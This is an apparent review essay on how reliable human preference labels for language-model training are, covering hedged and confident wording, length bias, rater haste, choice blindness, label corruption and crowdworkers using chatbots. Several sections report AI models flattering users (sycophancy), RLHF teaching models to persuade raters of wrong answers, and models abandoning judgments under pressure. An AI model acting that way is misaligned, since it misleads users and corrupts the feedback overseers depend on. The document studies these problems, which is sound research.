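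The results from the hidden instructions don't establish whether raters prefer confident answers. Cautious responses got the lowest quality scores, but the cautious instruction changed more than their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with that instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater could give that response a low score without preferring confidence. The assertive instruction is the better test of that preference, and it raised quality scores only slightly.

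The evidence about how training affects assertiveness is weaker still. At the same quality score, Llama 2 was more assertive than Cohere's model, Command. The three authors worked at Cohere or had collaborators there. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while Cohere had fine-tuned Command directly on preference scores. But the two models also differed in size and data, and the authors call this evidence preliminary. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites later work which found that RLHF pushes responses towards confidence, probably because annotators find confident responses more helpful. RLHF could also teach a model to convince raters of wrong answers, which other researchers have studied directly.

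### Newer experiments on confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted the errors themselves, so they did not need experts to find them. Each of their 800 crowdworkers saw one moral scenario with an image, a model's reasoning about it and the model's verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or invented a detail. The researchers varied only the words that signal certainty, using words such as "perhaps" and "seems" in some versions and "definitely" and "without doubt" in others.

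Confident wording made crowdworkers less likely to report errors. They reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The wording hardly changed their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system.

However, the percentages for tone seem to include sound explanations. Crowdworkers caught 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the inventions and 39.4% of the omissions, an average of 58%, well above the figure for any of the three tones. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, and the averages match only if the sound explanations are included. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, even in sound explanations. But the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that people also missed more real errors when the wording was confident.

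Raters can't penalize an error they don't notice. On seven-point scales, crowdworkers who missed a planted error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 and their trust in the system at 3.12, about as favourable as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who caught the error gave ratings of 3.30 and 1.99. People who already agree with a verdict may look less hard for mistakes, so agreement may be partly why they missed the error, and not only a result of missing it.

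Hedging helps readers most when it appears in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged a partner's moves in a puzzle. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the messages were generic, 57.1% when they were more detailed and 36.4% when they contained hedges. But the researchers had used the correct solution to decide where to hedge. When they used a model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted 50.2% of wrong moves. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language it tested.

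People sometimes value expressions of uncertainty. Everyone interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and some said they would use this to decide what to check. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty raised trust and satisfaction as well as accuracy. But a rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question sees the hedge only once and can't learn from experience whether that model hedges when it should.

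### Do raters like flattery?

An assistant can also gain approval by agreeing with the user, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model on factual questions while a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two sycophantic versions had instructions to validate the user mildly or strongly, and a baseline had no special instructions. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

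Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they gave the objective version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with users most of the time.

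The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions that had no right answer, so this experiment doesn't show that people knowingly choose falsehoods. The objective version may also have been less warm, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its willingness to disagree.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people were more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial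 Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated their likelihood of using a model again 13% higher when it was sycophantic, although one of the studies used hypothetical conversations.

In most of these experiments, people judged an assistant they had personally talked to. The tendency is weaker in preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) analysed three datasets: Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses; votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models on their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how far each response endorsed the user's claims.

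| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is harmless, because a good assistant should agree when the user is right. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable response had an advantage of about 14 percentage points in both the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data.

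Claims that deserved correction are more revealing, and the results for them differ between datasets. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the advantage was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in Anthropic's data, and people in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way. Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own messages, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked to imagine they had written the request. This may explain the difference, although the models, topics and instructions also varied.

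Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, varied how flattering an answer was while trying to keep the rest of it the same. They took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had a model write a more flattering version of each answer. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the more flattering version only about half the time. But a model had also written the questions, so the flattery wasn't directed at any of the judges. The result is therefore reassuring about raters who judge other people's conversations, but less so about ratings that developers collect from users about their own.

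### Length and usefulness

Raters often prefer longer answers. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. Length was also the most common difference Zhang and colleagues identified in pairs of answers that raters disagreed about. Neither result shows whether raters were responding to the length itself or to the extra content.

Leaderboards face the same difficulty, because a model can rise in the rankings by writing more. Chatbot Arena's operators published an analysis in 2024 that tries to separate style from substance. The usual method is to add a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

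P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b × d)))

As before, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The new quantity d is 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is longer, and b is the strength of the preference for length. The analyst estimates b and the scores together from the votes, then ranks the models by their scores alone. If b is 0.4, the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time. A shorter answer would need a score 0.4 higher than the longer one's to win half the time. The formula can also use the size of the length difference, or include similar terms for lists, headings and bold text.

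Adjusting votes for length may penalise a model for being thorough. Longer answers often contain more useful information, because they may cover an exception, explain a step or give an example. A formula based only on votes and word counts can't separate this from padding.

To separate the two, researchers have to change length and content independently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with two kinds of pair, one in which the longer answer has been padded without new facts and one in which the shorter answer has been cut off. The design was made for AI judges but would work equally well with people:

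| What guides the choice | Original or padded version? | Complete or cut-off version? |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Padded | Complete |
| Content | Original, or no preference | Complete |
| Neither | No pattern | No pattern |

Only the padded pairs distinguish a liking for length from a liking for content.

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to this test with human raters. They had a model exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Averaged over all five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12. They did favour list formatting, about as strongly as reward models did. But the rewriting sometimes changed the content too. In the paper's example of added length, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a remark about the stress hormone cortisol.

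*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that experienced professionals, in this case practising lawyers, also respond to length. The researchers had a model produce legal work at three levels of quality by asking for more or less depth, precision and nuance. The lawyers preferred the output meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, but that output was also longer 99.3% of the time.

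Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs again, with the lengths reversed. The researchers kept each excellent output and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent output by as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,500, the new version would have about 2,500. The lawyers had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of the original pairs, but they preferred it in 43.7% of the new ones.

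In the formula above, these results correspond to a quality difference of 0.30 and a length term of 0.56, so the longer of two equally good outputs would win about 64% of the time. Yang and colleagues use a simpler calculation and find that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original preference above chance. Both calculations assume that reversing the lengths changed nothing else. The lengthened versions may also have contained more useful analysis, since a model can't fill another thousand words with repetition alone, so the researchers don't call the whole effect a bias. The estimate is also rough, because the margin of error for the drop runs from 11 to 41 percentage points.

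In the original comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the better output didn't grow steadily with the difference in length. It was 64.0% for the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference and 65.7% for the quarter with the largest. If length influenced them, they may have noticed which output was longer but paid little attention to how much longer.

A longer answer can be both more useful and less accurate. An answer with 20 claims, 17 of them true, gives almost twice as much correct information as one with ten claims, nine of them true, but it contains three errors instead of one. Earlier studies have reached different conclusions about whether accuracy falls with length. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reviews several that found more errors in later or longer text, and one that found longer descriptions no more likely to contain made-up details. A preference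 label doesn't record whether the rater weighed the extra information against the extra errors or missed the errors.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to ask raters about accuracy separately. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall quality scores from the crowdworkers who had checked for errors. For almost every kind of error, these scores were more closely related to the errors than those of people who hadn't checked. The researchers conclude that a list of errors makes people take errors into account. But only the checkers' scores were compared with error marks made by the same person, so a general good or bad impression of an answer could have affected both and produced some of the stronger relationship.

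Even when asked separately about factual errors, crowdworkers found only about a fifth as many as the authors did, so asking people about errors doesn't guarantee that they check for them. The crowdworkers were paid 60p to examine two responses and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Yang and colleagues compared plain preferences with detailed scoring guides, which award points for particular elements and deduct them for problems such as invented facts. The lawyers' scores put the better output first in 54.2% of comparisons, against 66.9% for their plain preferences, and scoring took more than twice as long. However, the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the test favoured whichever method was more sensitive to length. The researchers estimate that plain preferences would have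 favoured the excellent output in only 57.0% of the follow-up pairs if length had been balanced. The guides also covered style and structure, so their poor result is weak evidence about how well a single question on accuracy would work.

The effect of fact-checking tools is less certain. Hosking and colleagues told all their error-checkers to use Wikipedia or Google, so the study had no comparison group without that instruction. In the puzzle experiment, hedges placed with knowledge of the solution reduced acceptance of wrong moves far more than hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. Similarly, a tool that flags doubtful claims would probably help raters only as far as its flags are correct.

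Expert raters may know more, but the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of their knowledge. In the 2023 study, the researchers found far more errors than the crowdworkers did, but they were also more motivated and probably took more time. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience, and reversing the answers' lengths still changed many of their choices. Yang and colleagues didn't check how well the lawyers detected factual errors, which is where expertise should help most.

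Hosking and colleagues suggest training and rewarding a selected group of raters, or combining several raters' judgments more carefully, but they tested neither. The method of combining judgments could matter a great deal. If three raters each independently catch 30% of factual errors, a majority vote would catch 22% of them, while counting every error that at least one rater reports would catch 66%. The second method would also produce more false alarms. If each rater wrongly objects to 15.5% of sound answers, as Park and colleagues' crowdworkers did, at least one of the three would object to 40% of them. Someone would still have to look up the facts to decide which objections were right.

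## How carefully do raters read before they choose?

Many raters earn less per hour if they take the time to check facts. On platforms that pay a fixed amount per task, a rater who finishes in half the time earns twice as much per hour. Other employers pay for time worked, but only up to a limit for each task.

AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour, between April and July 2025. Employers expected 69% of them to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those workers said this was often too little time to do the task accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, tasks expired after a maximum time, and workers received no pay for them.

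Other accounts are similar. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a report about a rater for Google's Gemini models whose time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Reading two such responses once takes about four minutes at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, leaving 11 minutes to check and rate them. In October 2026, the Turkish news site Bianet described a contractor whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. A former rater writing in SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* also found the time limits too short for careful work.

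These accounts show that some raters work under pressure, but not how many do or how it affects their labels. The union recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Many respondents did other work, such as moderating content or rating search results. More than 60% had at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the expected time was too short, so workers don't always respond to a short limit by rushing.

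A contractor quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* admitted to sometimes choosing at random. Raters who rush or guess are hard to catch, because either response could be someone's honest preference. Suppose that careful raters match a trusted colleague's label on 70% of pairs, while someone who picks at random matches it on 50%. If a company rechecks 20 pairs per person and dismisses anyone with fewer than 14 matches, it will catch 94% of the random pickers but also dismiss 39% of the careful raters. With 100 rechecked pairs and a cut-off of 60, it would miss less than 3% of the random pickers and dismiss less than 3% of the careful raters, but it would have to pay for 100 extra labels per rater.

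### Stopping before the end

Survey researchers call it *satisficing* when people settle for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term in the 1950s, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick later applied it to questionnaires. Krosnick argued that people satisfice more when a question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it, and when they have little motivation. A rater who satisfices might read only the first paragraph of each response, or glance at both and choose the longer one.

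A rater can have good reason to stop reading early. If a response starts from a misunderstanding of the question, the rest will seldom make up for it. Researchers therefore need to know both where raters stop and whether stopping there makes their choices worse.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters read. They took 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, leaving out the longest texts, and recruited 300 people on Prolific. Their interface blurred all the text, so participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Each participant received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. A prompt and its two responses had 356 words on average. The researchers call the resulting dataset PreferRead.

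Participants rested the mouse on about 55% of the words in the responses long enough to count as reading them. Nobody would reach 100%, because readers barely pause on words such as "the". Participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose.

de Langis and colleagues suspect that people recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. The reverse is also possible, since someone who stops early may miss the part that would have changed their mind. Rereading may explain some of the difference too. Participants went back to the response they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%, and a second visit gave them another chance to read words they had skipped.

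Agreement between participants was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 63% if they chose each side equally often. Their choices matched the original labels 59% of the time. Both figures are close to the 63% in Anthropic's early work, so the unusual interface doesn't seem to have changed people's consistency much.

People who disagreed read almost as much as people who agreed, 57% of the words against 58%, so skimming was probably not a major cause of disagreement. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the responses. This suggests that many disagreements came from pairs that were hard to judge.

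Skimming could still do some harm that the comparison doesn't show. Easy pairs need less reading and raters agree on them more often, which could offset any disagreement that skimming causes on difficult pairs. Two raters who both stop before a mistake in the last paragraph will also agree. A better test would put a decisive error near the end of some responses and require half the raters, chosen at random, to read that far.

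### Choices that raters did not make

We might expect a rater who has thought about a choice to remember it a moment later. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with an experiment on choice blindness, which means failing to notice that someone has swapped your choice for another. In the 2005 study that introduced the method, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters then secretly showed them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases.

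Wu's 50 participants, also from Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's data. In ten of the 20 comparisons, they then saw a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain their choice. Four of those ten times, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

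One question asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response about the planet Venus, but the next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Wu used language models to classify all 200 explanations and then checked the classifications by hand:

| What the explanation drew on | Swaps |
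|---|---|
| The participant objected that this was not their choice | 18 (9.0%) |
| The response they had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The response shown on the page | 42 (21.0%) |
| Nothing specific, as in "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

People clearly adopted the wrong response's content in only about a fifth of cases. In more than a third, they gave reasons that fitted their real choice, perhaps writing from memory without rereading the page. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have taken it for a technical fault, or worked it out only while answering the questionnaire. The 91% is therefore the share of swaps that people didn't report, which may be higher than the share they didn't notice.

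The experiment swapped participants' choices after they had made them, so it can't show that the choices were careless or wrong. Someone may weigh two responses properly, choose the better one and forget the details seconds later. In ordinary labelling, the platform stores the first click and nobody swaps it. Wu's argument that people who notice a swap and stay silent produce the same corrupted training signal as people who notice nothing therefore doesn't apply there. The experiment does show that many participants had only a weak grasp of their reasons, and that a written explanation is poor evidence of why someone chose a response.

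Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, none of them among today's strongest. Each model chose between the responses in 200 pairs and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Unlike the human participants, however, the models could consult their first answers, which were still in the conversation.

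When Wu left only the choice in the conversation, without the explanation, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. The surge from near zero to over 50% in the abstract is the result for DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted the statement. Wu also reports that models accepted it more often when their preference was weak, but "weak" here means only that the model's choice differed from the human label, which can happen even when the model's preference is strong.

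Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This result covers only thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. Giving in this easily is a serious problem for a judge that people can argue with, but an AI labeller that gives one verdict per pair never faces such pressure.

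### How much careless labelling can a reward model absorb?

Wu's third experiment tested how wrong labels affect training. Wu randomly reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on the results and compared them with models trained on the original labels. Wu used two types of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, and tested them all on 8,552 other pairs whose labels were unchanged.

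When Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one, the average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved. But pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, barely changed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

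The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures behave so differently. Suppose that raters choose A over B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If one label in six is then reversed, the share of labels favouring A becomes:

0.90 × 5/6 + 0.10 × 1/6 = 0.77

This corresponds to a score difference of 1.2, so the difference almost halves. But A still scores higher than B, so the pair still counts as correct.

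A halved score difference doesn't necessarily mean a much worse reward model, because all the differences can shrink while the ranking stays the same. The share of pairs that the model ranks differently is more informative. For the smaller model, that share was 11% of test pairs when Wu reversed 10% of the labels, 20% when Wu reversed 30%, and 44% when Wu reversed half.

Wu also tested whether the corrupted reward models could still pick good answers from pools of different sizes, with up to 64 candidates per prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. Choosing from more candidates helped less as corruption rose, and did not help at all at 50%. The result at 50% was almost inevitable, because reversing half the labels at random leaves no preference to learn. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of candidates, but the highest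 of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of four even if the scores are unrelated to answer quality.

A rater who guesses still picks the response they would have preferred half the time. Reversing 16% of labels is therefore equivalent to raters guessing on about a third of pairs, and reversing 33% to guessing on about two-thirds. By this measure, reward models tolerate a lot of random carelessness.

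However, Wu reversed labels in data that already contained mistakes. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. If both groups made independent mistakes equally often, and all their disagreements were mistakes, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. The true rate could be lower if some disagreements reflect differences in taste, or higher if the groups tend to make the same mistakes.

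Hurried raters may also do more harm than raters who guess at random. If they tend to choose the longer response when they haven't read to the end, their errors favor length, and the reward model learns to favor it too. Even random errors increased the influence of length in Wu's experiment, where the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

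Raters are probably most likely to guess when two responses are close in quality. Wu tested this case by reversing only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences. This changed the smaller model's ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the 30% with the largest differences were reversed. The result is surprising because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a close pair contains little information about which response is better, so reversing it should have little effect. Other researchers should repeat the test before developers rely on the result.

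### Speed and fatigue

Comparing long responses properly can take several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators compare answers to difficult questions about a document. An ordinary choice between two answers took about seven minutes (419 seconds), more than twice as long as it typically took Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who probably had shorter texts to read.

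*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports how fast raters worked from the beginning of a job to the end. Seven students received $100 each to compare 60 pairs of short stories within a week. For every pair, they made six choices, one overall and five on qualities such as empathy and engagement. They took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, and their pace stayed stable. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one said fatigue would have changed their answers and two said it might have.

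A consistent pace is only indirect evidence that a rater reads carefully throughout. The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair of stories. Each pair came to about 900 words, so even if the six choices took no time, this student would have had to read 500 words a minute, about twice the typical speed. The researchers kept the student's answers partly because the student was a professional reader with a consistent pace. They also found that leaving those answers out changed the results by only two to four percentage points, about as much as leaving out a slower student's. But people can skim at a consistent pace, and one person in seven has a limited effect on an average whether or not they read the stories.

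The students could also stop when they were tired, so their steady pace is weak evidence about contractors who work eight hours a day against a timer. To measure fatigue, researchers could show raters the same pairs early and late in a session and check whether their choices become less consistent. They could also plant errors throughout the session and count how many of them raters catch at each point. A smaller test is possible with PreferRead, where each participant saw ten pairs in random order. The mouse recordings would show whether people skipped more by the tenth pair.

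### Do checks make raters more careful?

An attention check is a task with an obvious right answer, such as a pair in which one response belongs to a different prompt. A check takes about as long as an ordinary comparison, so using one in every 20 tasks raises the cost of labelling by about 5%. The check will catch raters who read nothing, but not those who read only the first few lines of each response, because a mismatched response is obvious from the start.

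Passing such checks doesn't guarantee consistent choices either. The raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* had passed two and still often disagreed about persuasiveness, though that is also a matter of taste. Screening people by their record has similar limits. Wu admitted only people with an approval rating of at least 95% on Prolific, as did de Langis and colleagues, but these raters still skipped the ends of responses and let swaps pass.

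de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response. They didn't test this, but it targets the part that raters skip. It would also make raters finish responses that they had good reason to abandon, which costs money without improving those labels. A developer could limit the expense by asking such questions about only a sample of pairs, without telling raters in advance which ones.

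Requiring written reasons might make people read more carefully before they choose, but Wu's experiment can't test this because every participant had to explain about half of their choices, leaving no comparison group. Written reasons worked badly as a check afterwards. When participants failed to report a swap, their explanations were as long as those for their real choices and took as long to write, so an auditor couldn't use length or timing to tell them apart.

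CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators not only to choose between two responses but also to highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons for each highlight. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per response. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 36 seconds (9%) longer than a plain choice, probably because reading the long responses already took most of the time. On a task that raters normally finish in two minutes, another 36 seconds would be a 30% increase.

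The researchers then had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, and trained an assistant on pairs in which the newer version counted as better. People preferred this assistant to one trained on the plain choices. Its 169-point lead on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, means it would win about 73% of comparisons, with a wide margin of error from 51% to 81%.

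Much of this gain may come from the rewriting, which produced pairs with a clear, specific improvement. The experiment doesn't show that marking passages made the annotators choose more carefully, since the researchers didn't compare choices made with and without marking. The annotators agreed moderately on which response was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, and hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. But a detailed criticism of a response's last paragraph is evidence that the rater read that far, which a choice between A and B alone can't provide.

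## Are labels bought as human really made by humans?

A detailed criticism of a response shows that the rater read the response only if the rater wrote the criticism. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone paid to write or judge text has been able to pass the work to a language model. The labels behind InstructGPT and Anthropic's early work predate ChatGPT, so humans probably made them, but buyers of newer labels can be less sure.

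### The first estimates

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Around 1 June 2023, the workers summarised abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words, for $1 per summary. The researchers chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries.

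The researchers trained their own detector because ready-made ones were too unreliable. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that they had generated with ChatGPT. They trained theirs on human writing, made up of the abstracts and 128 summaries from a 2019 study, and on 320 summaries that ChatGPT had produced from the workers' instructions. In tests, their detector was right 99% of the time, and 97% of the time when the abstract was not in its training data.

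The detector gives each summary a probability of being model-written. The researchers found that 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) scored above 50%, and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. Their published estimate of 33–46% therefore reflects only the choice of cut-off. With so few summaries, the margins of error widen that range to 20–61%.

The researchers also recorded what workers typed and pasted. Five workers wrote their summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human. This is a weak test, because a detector that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still have a 5% chance of passing it. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, since many workers pasted passages from the abstract. But 13 of the pasted summaries had little text in common with the abstract, and the detector flagged ten of them. The pasted text most likely came from a chatbot, although a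 worker could also have written it in another program.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023 for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). In the first of two experiments, about 160 people received no instructions about language models. The researchers estimated that 33% to 35% of them used one, depending on how they turned the detector's probabilities into a total. The detector flagged 55% of the summaries for which workers had copied and pasted text and 9% of the others, though it had no information about pasting.

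In the second experiment, the researchers tried to prevent workers from using language models. They divided 720 people among nine versions of the task, which combined three kinds of request with three kinds of hurdle. The indirect request asked workers to use their own words, and the direct one told them not to use a language model. The table shows estimated language model use in each version.

| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
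|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either hurdle cut estimated model use by more than 40%, but about one worker in six still used a model. The hurdles would probably work less well today. According to the published version of the study, ChatGPT became able to read images while the researchers were still writing.

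Asking workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT was unreliable. The researchers identified 31 workers who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of the ChatGPT website, and only 11 of them admitted using it. Of the other 689 workers, 31 said they had used it. Workers who admitted using ChatGPT took about 22% less time than those who didn't, so anyone on a fixed fee had a financial reason to use it.

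The model-written summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40.1% of the abstracts' important keywords compared with 31.2% for human summaries. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer keywords, so a buyer who enforces a ban may get worse summaries. But the model-written summaries were much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity compared with 27.1% for human ones. This similarity matters more for preference labels, because developers collect several labels per pair partly to find out where people differ.

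### From writing to clicking

These estimates come from summarising abstracts, which requires writing, so they don't carry over to preference labels, which take only a click. A rater who wants to save effort can guess, which is quicker than pasting a prompt and two responses into a chatbot. But guessing is risky when a company checks labels against those of trusted colleagues. A good model will match those colleagues more often than guessing would, so strict checks could make using a chatbot more attractive. Many labelling jobs also require written reasons, and the 2023 results apply more directly to those jobs.

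The published version predicts that workers will use language models for multiple-choice questions too, if they don't already, but gives no estimate. A search found no estimate for preference labels or other multiple-choice tasks, so the share of supposedly human preference labels that come from language models is unknown.

More recent evidence is also mostly about written work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 reported seeing model-written responses, as did 60% of those with more than five years' experience. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

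The 44% is a share of researchers, and it could be far higher or lower than the share of workers who use a model. A researcher who found one suspicious answer among a thousand counts the same as one who found hundreds. Researchers who had encountered the problem may also have been more likely to respond. But some of the 56 who reported nothing may have missed it or never looked. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a finding that 34% of Prolific participants say they use language models for open-ended questions.

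Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions, such as warnings and attention checks. They usually recognised model-written answers by their style or by how quickly workers submitted them. Only five used automated detectors, and nine were told by the workers. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

Companies that produce training data for chatbots face the same problem. Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Contractors on one such project rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses to real users.

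The documents forbid reviewers, who check other contractors' work, from using AI, even for grammar or translation. They also forbid AI detectors, calling them unreliable. Reviewers have to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast work. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, in case contractors learn to hide it.

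The contractors' accounts are anonymous. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, said on the record that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. International Business Times noted that the 404 Media report contained no detailed public reply from OpenAI.

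Mercor's statement and the documents show that the industry considers the problem serious enough to write rules against it. They don't show how common the problem is, and we can't estimate a percentage from one anonymous contractor's "tons". The people reviewers catch may not be typical. Wording and punctuation can reveal that someone wrote criticisms with a chatbot, but of the reported signs, only speed would reveal that someone copied its choice between A and B.

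### What a click can reveal

Text detectors can't identify preference labels copied from an AI model, because they rely on patterns in wording and a choice between A and B contains none. A copied choice is identical to the same choice made by a person, so any evidence of copying has to come from the rater's behaviour or from patterns across many labels.

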